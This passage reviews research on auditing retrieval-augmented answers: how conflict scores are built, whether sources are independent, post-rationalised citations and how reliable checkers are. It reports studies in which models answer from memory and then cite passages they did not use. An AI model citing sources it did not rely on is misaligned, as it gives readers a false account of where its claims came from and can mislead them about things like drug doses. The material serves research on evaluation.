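The instructions made almost no difference, and the detailed rules raised Qwen's score. The models may still have followed them. For example, an answer might report the disagreement about Orvelin openly by saying, "The label recommends an empty stomach, but a pharmacy recommends taking it with food." If the splitter turns this into "take Orvelin on an empty stomach" and "take Orvelin with food", both claims are in conflict, and the answer scores as badly as one that hides the dispute. Liu and colleagues suggest that such splitting may explain their results. The experiment cannot distinguish one-sided reports from balanced ones until someone scores the same reports with their attributions intact.

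The ratio scores show more clearly which side the models took. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.4-mini's ratio was 0.15, although half of its claims were in conflict. This means that, on average, at most about 28% of the relevant documents contradicted a disputed claim, so the model mostly sided with the majority of its sources.

### What the two scores reward

The scores can differ sharply from each other and from the usual rule. The third row of the next table shows another of the paper's examples, the claim that IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, is not fundamentally more secure than IPv4.

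| Supporting documents | Contradicting documents | Usual rule | In conflict? | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | Pass | No | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | Pass | Yes | 0.05 |
| 1 | 5 | Pass | Yes | 0.83 |
| 0 | 6 | Fail | No | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Fail | No | Undefined |

A claim that every document contradicts is not "in conflict", because no document supports it. It gets the same count score as a claim that every document supports, but the worst possible ratio. An answer made up entirely of claims that every document contradicts would have a perfect count score of 0. A model could improve its count score by replacing a disputed claim with a plainly false one. The count score is therefore safe to use only alongside a measure of support.

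In the second row, a single bad page is enough to mark a sound claim as disputed. The ratio barely changes, so it is less affected by an isolated error. But neither score accounts for source quality, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The label supports "Take Orvelin on an empty stomach", yet that claim gets the same scores as "Take Orvelin with food".

Copied pages make this worse. If four other websites repeated the pharmacy's instruction, one source would support the label's instruction and five would contradict it, for a ratio of 0.83. The pharmacy's instruction would have a ratio of 0.17, so the score would favour the wrong answer.

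Some conflicts also don't belong in the answer. Under Cattan and colleagues' categories, a model should ignore misinformation. About half of the conflicts in ConflictBench (634 of 1,280) come from sets in which researchers had planted false passages. In another 291, the documents concern different subjects that share a name, so the answer needs a clearer claim rather than a hedge. Recognising these conflicts is useful, but lowering the score by hedging would often be wrong.

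Finally, a document counts as supporting a claim if it supports any part of it. Liu and colleagues chose this rule for qualified claims, such as one that recommends vaccination except for people with severe allergies, so that documents on either the recommendation or the exceptions would count as support. The rule also counts blended claims as supported. Each of the two passages behind the earlier claim that "a twelve-month trial of 600 adults found fewer relapses" supports part of the claim and neither contradicts it, so both of the claim's scores are 0, the best possible score.

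A stricter rule, tested on 100 items, raised accuracy only from 92% to 93%. However, many claims in ConflictBench state a single fact, such as an island's location, and partial support matters little for those.

### Checking whether sources are independent

Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, address the problem of copied pages. Their audit asks six questions in order and stops at the first failure:

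1. Does the main claim cite a relevant document?
2. Do at least two cited documents support it?
3. Do those documents go back to at least two independent origins?
4. If the sources conflict, does the answer acknowledge it?
5. Does the answer attribute each side to its source or, if the sources agree, claim no more than they do?
6. If there is a conflict, does the answer weigh the sources' authority, their dates and their internal consistency?

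They applied it to 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All the answers had already passed a check for correctness, but 85 (33%) failed the third question because the pages they cited did not provide independent support. Only 144 answers reached the question about conflicts, and 32 of those (22%, or 12.5% of all 256) overlooked a conflict.

The second question is too strict for some topics. An answer about how to take Orvelin that cited only the drug label would fail, even though the label is the best source and a second website would add little.

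### Showing the reader both sides

In *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) give the reader two lists for each claim instead of reducing the disagreement to a single score. One list has passages that appear to support the claim, and the other has passages that appear to refute it. Their example is a claim that there were fewer than 40,626 confirmed coronavirus cases on 10 February 2020. One version of a Wikipedia paragraph put the number at 40,625 and another at 40,627, so the first goes on the supporting list and the second on the refuting list.

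A model scores how strongly each passage supports the claim, and the method needs a cutoff for the list. To find one, the researchers use *n* claims whose supporting passages they already know. They record the score of the strongest supporting passage for each claim and rank these scores from highest to lowest. If α is the acceptable rate of failure, the cutoff is the score at position

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

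where the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 claims and a failure rate of 10%, the cutoff is the 901st score. Every passage that reaches it goes on the list. The researchers set the cutoff for refuting passages separately in the same way.

This guarantees that the list of support will include at least one truly supporting passage with probability at least 1 − α (90% here). The same holds for the list of refutation, and both lists succeed with probability at least 1 − 2α (80%). The guarantee holds only if the search found such a passage in the first place and the new claims come from the same mix as the claims used to set the cutoff.

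The lists met the 90% target on 2,000 claims from VitaminC, a benchmark built from Wikipedia revisions, reaching 92% for support and 93% for refutation. Both lists succeeded for 84% of the claims that had evidence on each side. On FEVER, the figures fell to 83% and 82%, even though the researchers had reset the cutoffs using other FEVER claims. The gap narrowed when they shuffled the claims first, which suggests that the two groups of claims came from different mixes of pages.

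The lists also contain many wrong passages. On VitaminC, the support lists averaged 3.3 passages, and fewer than half the passages on a typical list supported the claim. One correct passage is enough to alert a reader, but counting sources, as ConflictScore does, requires all the correct ones. A stricter version of the method included every supporting passage for 92% of claims, up from 46%, but its lists averaged 8.3 passages.

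The method can also give an overall verdict, but the guarantee does not cover it. In a small trial with live search, a model's answers produced 194 claims, most of them remarks about missing information. The search had found no supporting passage for 176 of the claims, yet the method labelled more than half of these as supported. It never abstained on the 142 claims that had no evidence for or against them. The lists are therefore more useful to a person who will read them than to an automatic audit that needs a verdict.

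### Looking for contradictions beyond the retrieved passages

None of these methods can detect a contradiction in a document that the search did not return. *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) describes a system that searches for both each claim and its negation, to find evidence for and against the claim. Writing a true negation can be difficult. In one of the paper's examples, "5% of perinatal mortality is due to low birth weight" becomes "95% of perinatal mortality is not due to low birth weight". The two statements mean the same thing, so evidence for the second would not contradict the claim.

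A company that controls its own documents can check them all before anyone asks a question. *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (González and Díaz, 2026) proposes an audit with three levels. At the first level, a model extracts facts from every document as a subject, an attribute and a value, and a program flags any attribute for which two documents give different values. For Orvelin, the program could flag "how to take" and list the label and the pharmacy page as the conflicting documents. The second level measures how closely the retrieved passages match the question. At the third, a model scores from 0 to 1 how well the answer agrees with all the retrieved passages, and explains any contradiction.

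To test the audit, the researchers combined five accurate documents with five copies containing false values. The program flagged 58 of 882 attributes. On average, the passages retrieved from this collection matched the questions more closely than those from the three other test collections, but its answers agreed least with the retrieved passages. Measuring how closely passages matched the questions therefore did not reveal the contradictions.

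Four answers in this test were correct but scored only 0.41 for agreement. One gave the speed of light as 299,792,458 metres per second, while a retrieved passage gave about 250,000 kilometres per second. Another gave the right date for the execution of Louis XVI, but a passage dated it a week later. A low score is therefore a reason to inspect the sources rather than evidence that the answer is wrong. In these cases, the useful part was the explanation, which identified the false statement to correct.

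The first level can miss conflicts because the model does not extract every fact (it extracted 34 of 40 selected facts from the accurate documents) and because the program treats "Spain" and "Kingdom of Spain" as different subjects. It can also flag two correct values as conflicting if the extracted facts omit their dates. González and Díaz used the same model to write and score the answers, and they did not establish the score below which someone should review the sources.

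## Whether the cited passage was actually used

As in the Berlin example, a model can answer from memory and then cite a document that agrees, and a support check will not detect this. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025), the published version of the paper behind that example, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the claim, and faithful if the document also helped to cause the claim. They call answering first and finding a matching passage afterwards "post-rationalisation".

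To detect it, researchers change what the model reads and see how its output changes.

### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues suspected that models choose some citations by matching words. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter Cohere model specially trained to write cited answers. When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and asked again. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage along with the original two.

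They repeated this for hundreds of questions and counted the cases where the original statement reappeared. The model cited the altered passage for that statement in 12% of cases when the passage came from an unrelated question. It did so in 57% of cases when the passage was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and in 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

The paper's abstract overstates the result when it says that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness", because 57% is the share of altered passages that received a citation. The two original citations for Carl Weathers may well have been faithful. Command R+ also cited an average of three of the five passages per statement, so on a second attempt it might have cited some of the previously uncited passages even without the alterations.

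Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control for this. They used a smaller open model, Qwen2.5 7B, set to always pick the most probable next word. Without the planted words, it would repeat its first answer and leave the passage uncited, so the planted words must have caused any new citation. The model could cite only one passage per sentence, so it could cite the altered passage only by moving the citation from another one. It did so for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions with Wikipedia passages, and for 2.9% on a set with other web pages.

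In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model could have been following instructions rather than post-rationalising. The prompt required answers from the passages, and the words were now in that passage. The test also cannot show where the answer came from, since the model may have read Ledger's name in the article about him both times.

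Three search agents that other researchers had trained from this model, with rewards for correct answers, did no better than the model on the same test. One was 3 percentage points worse on the web pages. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more, and the agents could not run their own searches.

Evidence from inside a model also suggests that citing and answering may be partly separate. van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B short questions with either a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", or an irrelevant one. They copied internal signals from one run into the other to find which ones made the model start a citation. Whether it did so depended heavily on whether a name such as "Uganda" appeared in both the question and the document. The signals at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most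 decisive. Amplifying the parts of the model involved in citing restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers.

However, a faithful citation would also depend on matching names, because a document about another country is not evidence about Uganda. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they could not tell how much the two processes overlap.

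### Changing a fact in every passage

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested where the answer came from by changing the facts in the passages:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages. A program finds a number, often a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages.
2. The program replaces that number with a false one everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
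3. The model answers the question again. If it gives the false number, the answer counts as coming from the passages. If it gives the original number, the answer counts as coming from memory.

For a question about the film *Smokey and the Bandit*, the altered passages contained the year 1952. Qwen2.5 7B still wrote 1977, the true year, and cited three of the passages. On another question it followed the altered passages and dated the first iPhone to 29 June 1967.

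The table gives the results for six open models on 800 questions each. The percentages in the second column cover only the answers the program could classify.

| Model | Answers from memory | Memory answers with a citation | Passage answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% (6 of 498) | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% (27 of 417) | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% (38 of 456) | 95% | 94% |
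| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% (35 of 426) | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% (56 of 420) | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% (70 of 446) | 94% | 98% |

The four larger models added citations to answers from memory about as often as to answers from the passages, so readers could not tell from a citation whether an answer came from memory or the passages. The two smallest models often left out citations.

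Larger Qwen models answered from memory more often, although the differences between the 3B, 7B and 14B models could be due to chance. Model family mattered at least as much as size. Llama answered from memory nearly twice as often as the Qwen model closest to it in size, and more often than the largest Qwen model. Abbas and colleagues did not test any of the leading commercial models, which are much larger, so their rates are unknown.

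The rate also depended on how far the researchers moved a date.

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (used in the main test) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Rejecting a date that is off by 150 years is good judgement. The paper acknowledges this in its appendix and describes the measure as "resistance to contradicting evidence" rather than provenance in general. The smallest change to the date comes closest to measuring provenance, because a reader would have little reason to doubt the false date. Qwen2.5 7B also answered from memory more often when the prompt included worked examples, 12.6% of the time with four examples compared with 5.4% with none.

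In 140 cases, about a quarter of its results, Qwen2.5 14B gave both the altered value and the value it had learned in training, and added a warning that the source looked wrong. This is more useful than giving either value alone. For example, it repeated the altered passages' claim that the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired in 2029, but added that this could be an error. The published rates count these answers as coming from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

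An earlier version of the test left the titles unchanged. A passage with the year 2029 in its text could still have the title "2016 Summer Olympics", so a model that wrote 2016 might have taken the year from the title. Correcting this cut Qwen2.5 7B's rate from 18.7% to 8.2% and Llama's from 22.3% to 15.7%.

Even the corrected rates do not measure how often models use memory when the passages are intact. A model that still answers 1977 after the passage is changed may have taken 1977 from the passage the first time. Qwen2.5 7B could produce 220 of the original values without any passages but followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases, so it might have relied on memory for some of those 191 when the passages were intact. The test also requires a number to change, so it cannot show whether a model took the word "only" or "may" from its source.

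### Did support checking fail, or only these checkers?

Abbas and colleagues then tested whether a support checker, a small entailment model, could pick out the answers that came from memory. They scored it by how often it rated a random answer from memory as less supported than a random answer from the passage. The average score across the six models was 0.51, where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect checker would score 1.

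A citation can pass a support check even if the model didn't use the cited passage. One proposed explanation is that the model answers from memory and then picks a passage that agrees with its answer. If that is the cause, a better support checker would not help.

But the cited passages in this test did not agree with the memory answers, because the researchers had removed the original number from every passage. The cited passage contained the answer's number for none of Qwen2.5 7B's 35 memory answers, compared with 96.5% of its cited passage answers. An accurate checker would have rejected the memory answers, but the entailment model, when given only the cited passage, gave them a higher average support score than the passage answers (0.329 against 0.214). Searching the cited passage for the answer's number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly.

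The appendices strengthen the case against the checkers. In one, Abbas and colleagues repeat the test with three more entailment models, and the 24 resulting scores range from 0.415 to 0.650. They take this to confirm their explanation, but the four checkers are all small models of similar design and may share a weakness. The researchers did not test a large language model instructed to compare the numbers. In another appendix, they explain that the checker accepts these citations because the claim and the passage share a topic, so it misses factual differences.

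Other checkers do notice changed numbers. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) used Wikipedia sentences from before and after someone revised a number, so that one version supported a claim and the other refuted it. Qwen3 8B, a general-purpose model, was right 91% of the time with no extra training for the task and 98% after training on such revisions. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) replaced the numbers in true claims with random ones. Given only instructions, the main models tested rejected 79 to 97% of the altered claims, and GPT-5 rejected 89%.

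Training can also make a checker worse at this. When Aarnes and Setty trained Qwen3 8B only on unaltered claims, the model did well on such claims but caught at most 13% of those they had made false by changing a number. It had apparently learned to check whether a claim resembled the evidence, without comparing the figures. The small entailment models may have the same problem, although nobody has tested that explanation.

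A large language model used as a checker might still misjudge the answers in *Cited but Unused*, because their claims are true but the cited passages are false. *InteGround* (2025) reports that language models used as checkers tend to fill gaps in the evidence from their own knowledge, while entailment models are more conservative. A checker that has also learned that *Smokey and the Bandit* came out in 1977 might accept that date even though the passage says 1952. Testing a language model checker on the same answers would show how much of the failure comes from the checkers.

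Support checking cannot show whether the model used the cited passage, as Abbas and colleagues say, but this limit follows from the definitions. If an unaltered passage contains the year 1977 and the model writes 1977 from memory, the citation is correct, and an accurate checker has to pass it. Their experiment tested a different case, in which the citations were incorrect and the checkers missed the errors.

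They also looked for better ways to detect answers from memory. The best methods compared the probability the model gave its answer with and without the passages, and scored about 0.79 on the same scale. Even among the answers that looked most suspicious, at most 45% came from memory, so most warnings would have been false alarms. The methods mainly detected what the model already knew. Qwen2.5 7B answered from memory in 13.2% of the cases where it could produce the value without the passages, and in 2.9% of the cases where it could not.

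### Removing one passage at a time

A removal test deletes one source, runs the model again and compares the two outputs. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, describe a system that does this for each retrieved document. Its influence score is

0.8 × (change in the answer's words) + 0.2 × (change in the citations)

Both changes range from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). The system then labels each document by whether the answer cited it and whether its score reached a threshold, usually the median score for that question.

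The paper gives one worked example, a question about whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited the two documents the benchmark lists as the right sources. The removal test sorted the ten retrieved documents as follows.

| | Score at or above the threshold | Score below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
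| Cited | 1 ("used") | 1 ("hallucinated citation") |
| Not cited | 7 ("uncited influential") | 1 ("low influence") |

The output changed a great deal whichever document was missing, including the cited one labelled a "hallucinated citation". The scores averaged 0.97 out of 1, so even the lowest of the ten must have been at least 0.65. They therefore do not establish Faizan and Alharthi's conclusion that a perfect set of citations can hide the influence of many uncited documents.

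The model, which had only 3 billion parameters, may have reworded its answer each time. "Both were American" and "Yes, they shared a nationality" have almost no words in common, so they would score as very different answers. A more informative test would check whether the claim itself changed.

The example is also the only removal result in the paper. Testing ten documents takes about eleven runs of the model per question, so Faizan and Alharthi switched the test off for their main evaluation of 7,405 questions. That evaluation reports a "citation fidelity" of 71.55%, which measures how well the titles of the cited documents match the benchmark's list. This score does not measure whether those documents support the answer or whether the model used them.

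Removal tests can miss influence as well. Suppose Orvelin's label and a pharmacy's website both restrict the drug to adults. If either document is removed, the model can still read the restriction in the other, so the answer stays the same even if the model used both. The answer also stays the same when the model remembers the fact. In *Cited but Unused*, scores based on removing one passage at a time only weakly distinguished answers drawn from memory from those drawn from passages (0.54 to 0.67). Changing a fact in every passage avoids this problem, because the model's memory and the passages then support different answers.

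### Does provenance matter to a reader who checks?

If the cited passage contains the whole claim, with its conditions and hedges, a reader who checks it has the same evidence whether the model retrieved the passage before or after generating the claim. For example, a six-month trial of Orvelin is equally strong evidence if the model produced the result from its training data and retrieved the paper afterwards. People also write from memory and look up the reference later, and readers rarely object if the reference supports the sentence.

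An answer can also be faithful to its source and still be false. The answer that dated the iPhone to 1967 followed its source exactly, while the answer about *Smokey and the Bandit* was correct even though it came from memory.

The best reason to care whether a model used the cited passage is that it may have started with a claim and then looked for a passage to support it. A model that starts from "Orvelin may reduce relapses" will find the small trial that supports this and can ignore the larger one that found no effect. The citation is correct, and checking it will not reveal the larger trial. But a model that works only from its passages can also present one side of a dispute, so proving that it used the cited passage would not solve this problem. Searching for contradicting sources is a more direct check.

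Khan and Bhuyan worry that a reader may find a claim's words in a passage and be reassured even though the answer came from elsewhere. But the passage in their example is the plot of a cartoon with four stray words at the end. A careful reader would see that it does not support the claim, so an ordinary support check should catch the problem.

The argument for provenance is stronger for readers who do not check citations. Van Dort and Heuss note that citations matter most to people who rely on AI for information but lack the expertise to judge the sources. Such a reader may trust a dose because the link goes to an official label. Wallat and colleagues cite evidence that misleading explanations can increase trust, but acknowledge that the effect of misleading citations still needs testing. They propose that a system answering from memory should leave out the citation or name "model memory"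 as the source. This would warn readers who never open the links, but leaving out a correct citation would also make the claim harder to check. A system could instead mark the answer as coming from memory and still link to a passage that supports it.

Developers also need to know whether a model used the cited passage because documents change. Suppose a new version of Orvelin's label cuts the maximum dose from 40 mg to 20 mg. A model that answers from memory could keep recommending 40 mg while citing the new label, and a patient who trusted the citation without opening the label could take twice the permitted dose. A developer could catch this before any patient does by changing the dose in a test copy of the label and asking the question again.

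## How far the checkers can be trusted, and what happens when they repair answers

When an audit reports that 33% of claims lack support, that figure includes the checker's mistakes. Researchers measure these mistakes by comparing the checker's verdicts with human verdicts, but people also disagree with each other, especially when a passage supports only part of a claim.

### Agreement on full, partial and no support

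*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* compares GPT-4o's labels with those of human assessors on the same pairs of sentences and cited passages. The labels matched for 56% of the 6,742 pairs that assessors judged from scratch. They matched for 72% of another 4,165 pairs, on other topics, where assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. The paper's counts also show the match rate for each label.

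| Assessor's label | GPT-4o agreed, assessor working from scratch | GPT-4o agreed, assessor shown its label |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 75% | 86% |
| Partial support | 49% | 72% |
| No support | 40% | 52% |
| All pairs | 56% | 72% |

The from-scratch figures imply a kappa of only about 0.33. GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors. When an assessor working from scratch found no support, GPT-4o chose "partial" 44% of the time and "full" 17% of the time. Seeing GPT-4o's label may have helped the assessors notice text they would have missed, or it may have swayed them.

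An independent judge then reassessed 537 of the disputed pairs. On those from the from-scratch group, the judge agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that a model can replace human assessors. But across the disputed pairs, the independent judge chose "full support" for half, the original assessors chose "no support" for 47%, and GPT-4o chose "partial support" for about half. Because their tendencies differ so much, the independent judge's labels cannot settle who was right.

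Some mistakes were clear. One assessor found no support for a claim that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gives both ages. Assessors overlooked text in the middle or at the end of passages, and sometimes seemed to rely on what they already knew. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of the answer's sentence and chose "full support". A checker that does this could accept "Orvelin reduced relapses in adults and children" when the passage covers only adults.

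Such errors matter less for ranking systems than for judging single claims. GPT-4o and the assessors put roughly nine out of ten pairs of systems in the same order (Kendall's τ above 0.79). In 2025, Upadhyay and colleagues found that the open model GPT-OSS 120B also ranked systems much as the assessors did but was less consistent with them on individual questions. Such a checker is therefore more reliable for a developer choosing between two systems than for a patient checking whether one sentence about a dose is supported.

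### Why other tests report higher agreement

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 models answer questions from clinical guidelines and back each claim with a word-for-word quote. A checker, DeepSeek V4 Flash, rated how far the quotes supported the claim. On a sample of 70 cases, two people agreed at a kappa of 0.85, and the checker's agreement with the two people was 0.86 and 0.81. In *Peerify* (2026), which tests claims from peer reviews, automated labels matched the human consensus on 271 of 300 claims (kappa of 0.87).

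A checker may still fail to match human judgments even when people agree closely with each other. *GANDR* (2026) describes a tool that audits legal answers. Two annotators with legal training chose from four labels for each claim and agreed on 88.5% of claims (kappa of 0.85), but the tool matched their shared verdicts on only 45.8% (kappa of 0.28). The tool often agreed with the annotators that a claim lacked full support but chose a different label for the problem.

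The annotators in these tests may also agree with each other more than ordinary readers would. Zhang and colleagues' two annotators were co-authors of the paper, and GANDR's were collaborators on the project. Three information scientists who checked citations in research articles for *Understanding before verifying* (2026) agreed somewhat less, with a kappa of about 0.75, even after several rounds of practice and revisions to the guidelines.

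Much of the disagreement concerns partial support. In Peerify, automated and human labels differed mainly over where it begins. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) reports that a scoring model labelled 40 of 100 claims "partial", while two annotators gave that label to only 10 and 3. This model was stricter than people, whereas GPT-4o had been more lenient.

Software had also cut short the passages that the same scoring model read for 49 of the 50 claims from the RAG system, and the model agreed with the annotators on only 17 of the 50. The amount of text a checker reads matters even when the software works. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the quotes fully supported 37% of Claude Opus 5's claims, but the figure rose to 85% when the checker could search the full guideline sections for missing evidence. The guidelines supported most of the claims, but the quotes were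 often too short to support the whole claim.

### What a benchmark score can hide

LLM-AggreFact, a common test for checkers, combines eleven sets of claims that people have checked against documents. Its leaderboard uses balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported ones. *GauntletScore* (2026) notes that two checkers can have the same balanced accuracy but make different errors.

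Suppose 29% of the claims in an audit are unsupported. One checker catches 95% of these and passes 65% of the supported claims. Another catches 65% and passes 95%. Both have a balanced accuracy of 80%, but the first flags 52% of all claims and the second 22%.

The rate at which a checker agrees with a human can mislead even more. In a small pilot, *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a standard tool called RAGAS flagged unsupported material in all 20 sampled answers. The author had judged five of them clean, so the tool agreed with the author 75% of the time even though it flagged every clean answer.

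Small differences on a leaderboard may mean little. GauntletScore's 95% interval is about two points wide, so a gap of one point may be due to chance. The reference labels can also be wrong, as they were for many of Gemini's apparent errors on ConflictBench. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) describes mistaken and ambiguous labels in fact-checking benchmarks.

### Widened populations and dropped hedges

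Overall agreement does not show whether a checker notices a missing "may" or "in adults". Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested this directly by making one small change to a scientific claim so that it went further. Three annotators independently judged whether the new version claimed more than the evidence allowed, and any two of them agreed about 85% of the time. The test used the 246 edits that most of the annotators confirmed.

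Seven models then rated how well each version stayed within the evidence. The researchers turned each model's ratings into verdicts using a separate cutoff, set so that at least 90% of harmless edits, such as changes in word order, left the verdict unchanged. The table gives the average share of edits that changed the verdict. The examples are invented.

| Change to the claim | Example | Verdict changed |
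|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier | "some patients" to "most patients" | 45% |
| Extension to a related field | "colitis" to "bowel disease" | 45% |
| Condition removed | "after earlier treatment failed" deleted | 38% |
| One observation becomes a general fact | "reduced relapses" to "reduces relapses" | 36% |
| Wider population | "adults" to "patients" | 30% |
| Intensifier added | "reduced" to "greatly reduced" | 24% |
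| Hedge removed | "may reduce" to "reduces" | 21% |
| Harmless edits | a new word order | 6% |

The models missed about four in five dropped hedges and seven in ten widened populations. All seven models were worse at detecting stronger commitment (a lost hedge or condition, or an added intensifier) than wider scope, although the gap was tiny for one. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, changing its verdict for 56% of the edits, while Llama 4 Scout did so for only 9%. A model might have detected some changes without moving its rating far enough to cross the cutoff.

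The seven models are small or inexpensive, so the results don't show how leading models would do. But auditors often choose cheap models because they have so many claims to check. One of the seven, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was the checker in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. It detected 36% of the changes in scope and 14% of the increases in commitment.

That casts doubt on some of Zhang and colleagues' counts. Of the 3,145 claims that the quotes did not fully support, the checker classed 115 as widening the scope, 293 as overstating the strength, and nearly all the rest as adding details. The two experiments used different prompts, but the true numbers of widened and overstated claims could well be higher. People checked a sample of 70 cases, which was too small to test these categories properly.

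The annotators in Chen and colleagues' experiment also rejected 19 of the 45 edits that turned an observation into a general fact, mostly because they thought the claim had not changed. This is another reason not to count every change of tense in Peters and Chin-Yee's results as an exaggeration. The paper's abstract suggests that Peters and Chin-Yee's accuracy prompt backfired because asking for accuracy narrows the scope of claims but strengthens commitment to them, though according to the main text, the researchers have not yet run an experiment to test this.

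Researchers have tested checkers on changed numbers more often, with mixed results. Small entailment models did no better than chance on the altered dates in *Cited but Unused*, while general-purpose models caught most altered figures in other tests. In *CoVeGAT*, Bader, Arunkumar and colleagues (2025) found that a checker based on text similarity could miss a change from "42 million" to "41 million" because the two sentences are almost identical. Their test is small and its scoring is hard to interpret, but this weakness is to be expected of the method. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) proposes changing one value throughout the source passages, so that a previously correct answer becomes unsupported and a good checker should reject it.

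Few tests isolate any of these errors, and nobody seems to have built one for blended claims. Such a test would need pairs of passages like F and G, which each support part of a claim but come from different trials.

### Correcting an audit for checker errors

If an auditor knows how often the checker is wrong, a simple formula can correct the overall result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests. Let *f* be the share of claims the checker flags, *s* the chance that it passes a supported claim, and *u* the chance that it flags an unsupported one. The estimated share of unsupported claims is

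*r* = (*f* + *s* − 1) / (*s* + *u* − 1)

Suppose a checker flags 33% of claims and is right 90% of the time on both kinds. Then *r* = (0.33 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.23 / 0.8, or about 29%.

Counting claims gives the same answer. If 290 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, the checker flags 261 of them and misses 29. It also wrongly flags 71 of the 710 supported claims, so it flags 332 in total, or 33%. The correction is small here because the two kinds of error partly cancel out. It matters more when fewer claims are unsupported. If the same checker flagged 15% of claims, the true rate would be about 6%, and if it flagged 10%, every flag could be a false alarm.

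In practice, an auditor has to estimate *s* and *u* from a validation sample, a set of claims that people have also judged. If the audit covers *n* claims and the sample has *m*ₛ supported and *m*ᵤ unsupported claims, the variance of *r* is approximately

[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*ₛ + *r*² *u*(1 − *u*)/*m*ᵤ] / (*s* + *u* − 1)²

The 95% range is *r* plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. The table shows this range for an audit of 1,000 claims with the same numbers as before. Half the claims in each validation sample are supported.

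| Validation sample | Estimated share of unsupported claims |
|---|---|
| Error rates known exactly | 25 to 32% |
| 1,000 claims | 24 to 33% |
| 100 claims | 20 to 38% |
| 20 claims | 11 to 47% |

With a sample of 20, the audit can hardly distinguish a good system from a bad one. Running the checker on more answers doesn't solve this, because even with a million audited claims, a sample of 100 would leave a range of 21 to 37%. Lee and colleagues add adjustments for small samples and suggest a short pilot to decide how many claims of each kind people should label. In this example, more of the labelling should go to supported claims, because they are more common and their error rate affects the result more.

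A weak checker makes the correction unstable. If it is right only 60% of the time on both kinds of claim, the denominator falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and any error in the numerator is multiplied by five. The formula also assumes that the checker's error rates are the same in the audit as in the validation sample. If the sample contains mostly blatant inventions and the audited answers contain mostly dropped hedges, the corrected figure will still be too low.

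The same problem arises when an auditor compares several models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming, without evidence, that a judge's error rates are the same for every model. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.10 higher than another model when Haiku was also the judge, but the two were indistinguishable when Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged them.

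### Deleting, replacing or rewriting claims

The formula corrects a total but cannot show which verdicts are wrong, and this matters when software uses the verdicts to change an answer. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared three kinds of repair on RAGTruth, a benchmark in which people have marked the unsupported words in models' answers.

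A detector selected 916 answers that seemed to contain unsupported material, and a program split them into 7,926 claims. A verifier, the model Qwen2.5 32B, then estimated the probability that the source supported each claim. It marked 3,014 claims for repair because their probability was below 50%.

In one example, the claim was "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", but the source did not mention the date. Deletion removed the whole claim. Substitution replaced it with the source's sentence, "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison." Rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison."

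If a rewrite failed a further check, the system tried source text instead, and if that failed too, it deleted the claim. As a result, all three methods deleted many claims. Substitution replaced 766 of the marked claims and deleted 2,248. The rewriting method used 913 rewrites and 459 pieces of source text, and deleted 1,642 claims.

Three models then judged whether each complete answer still contained anything unsupported.

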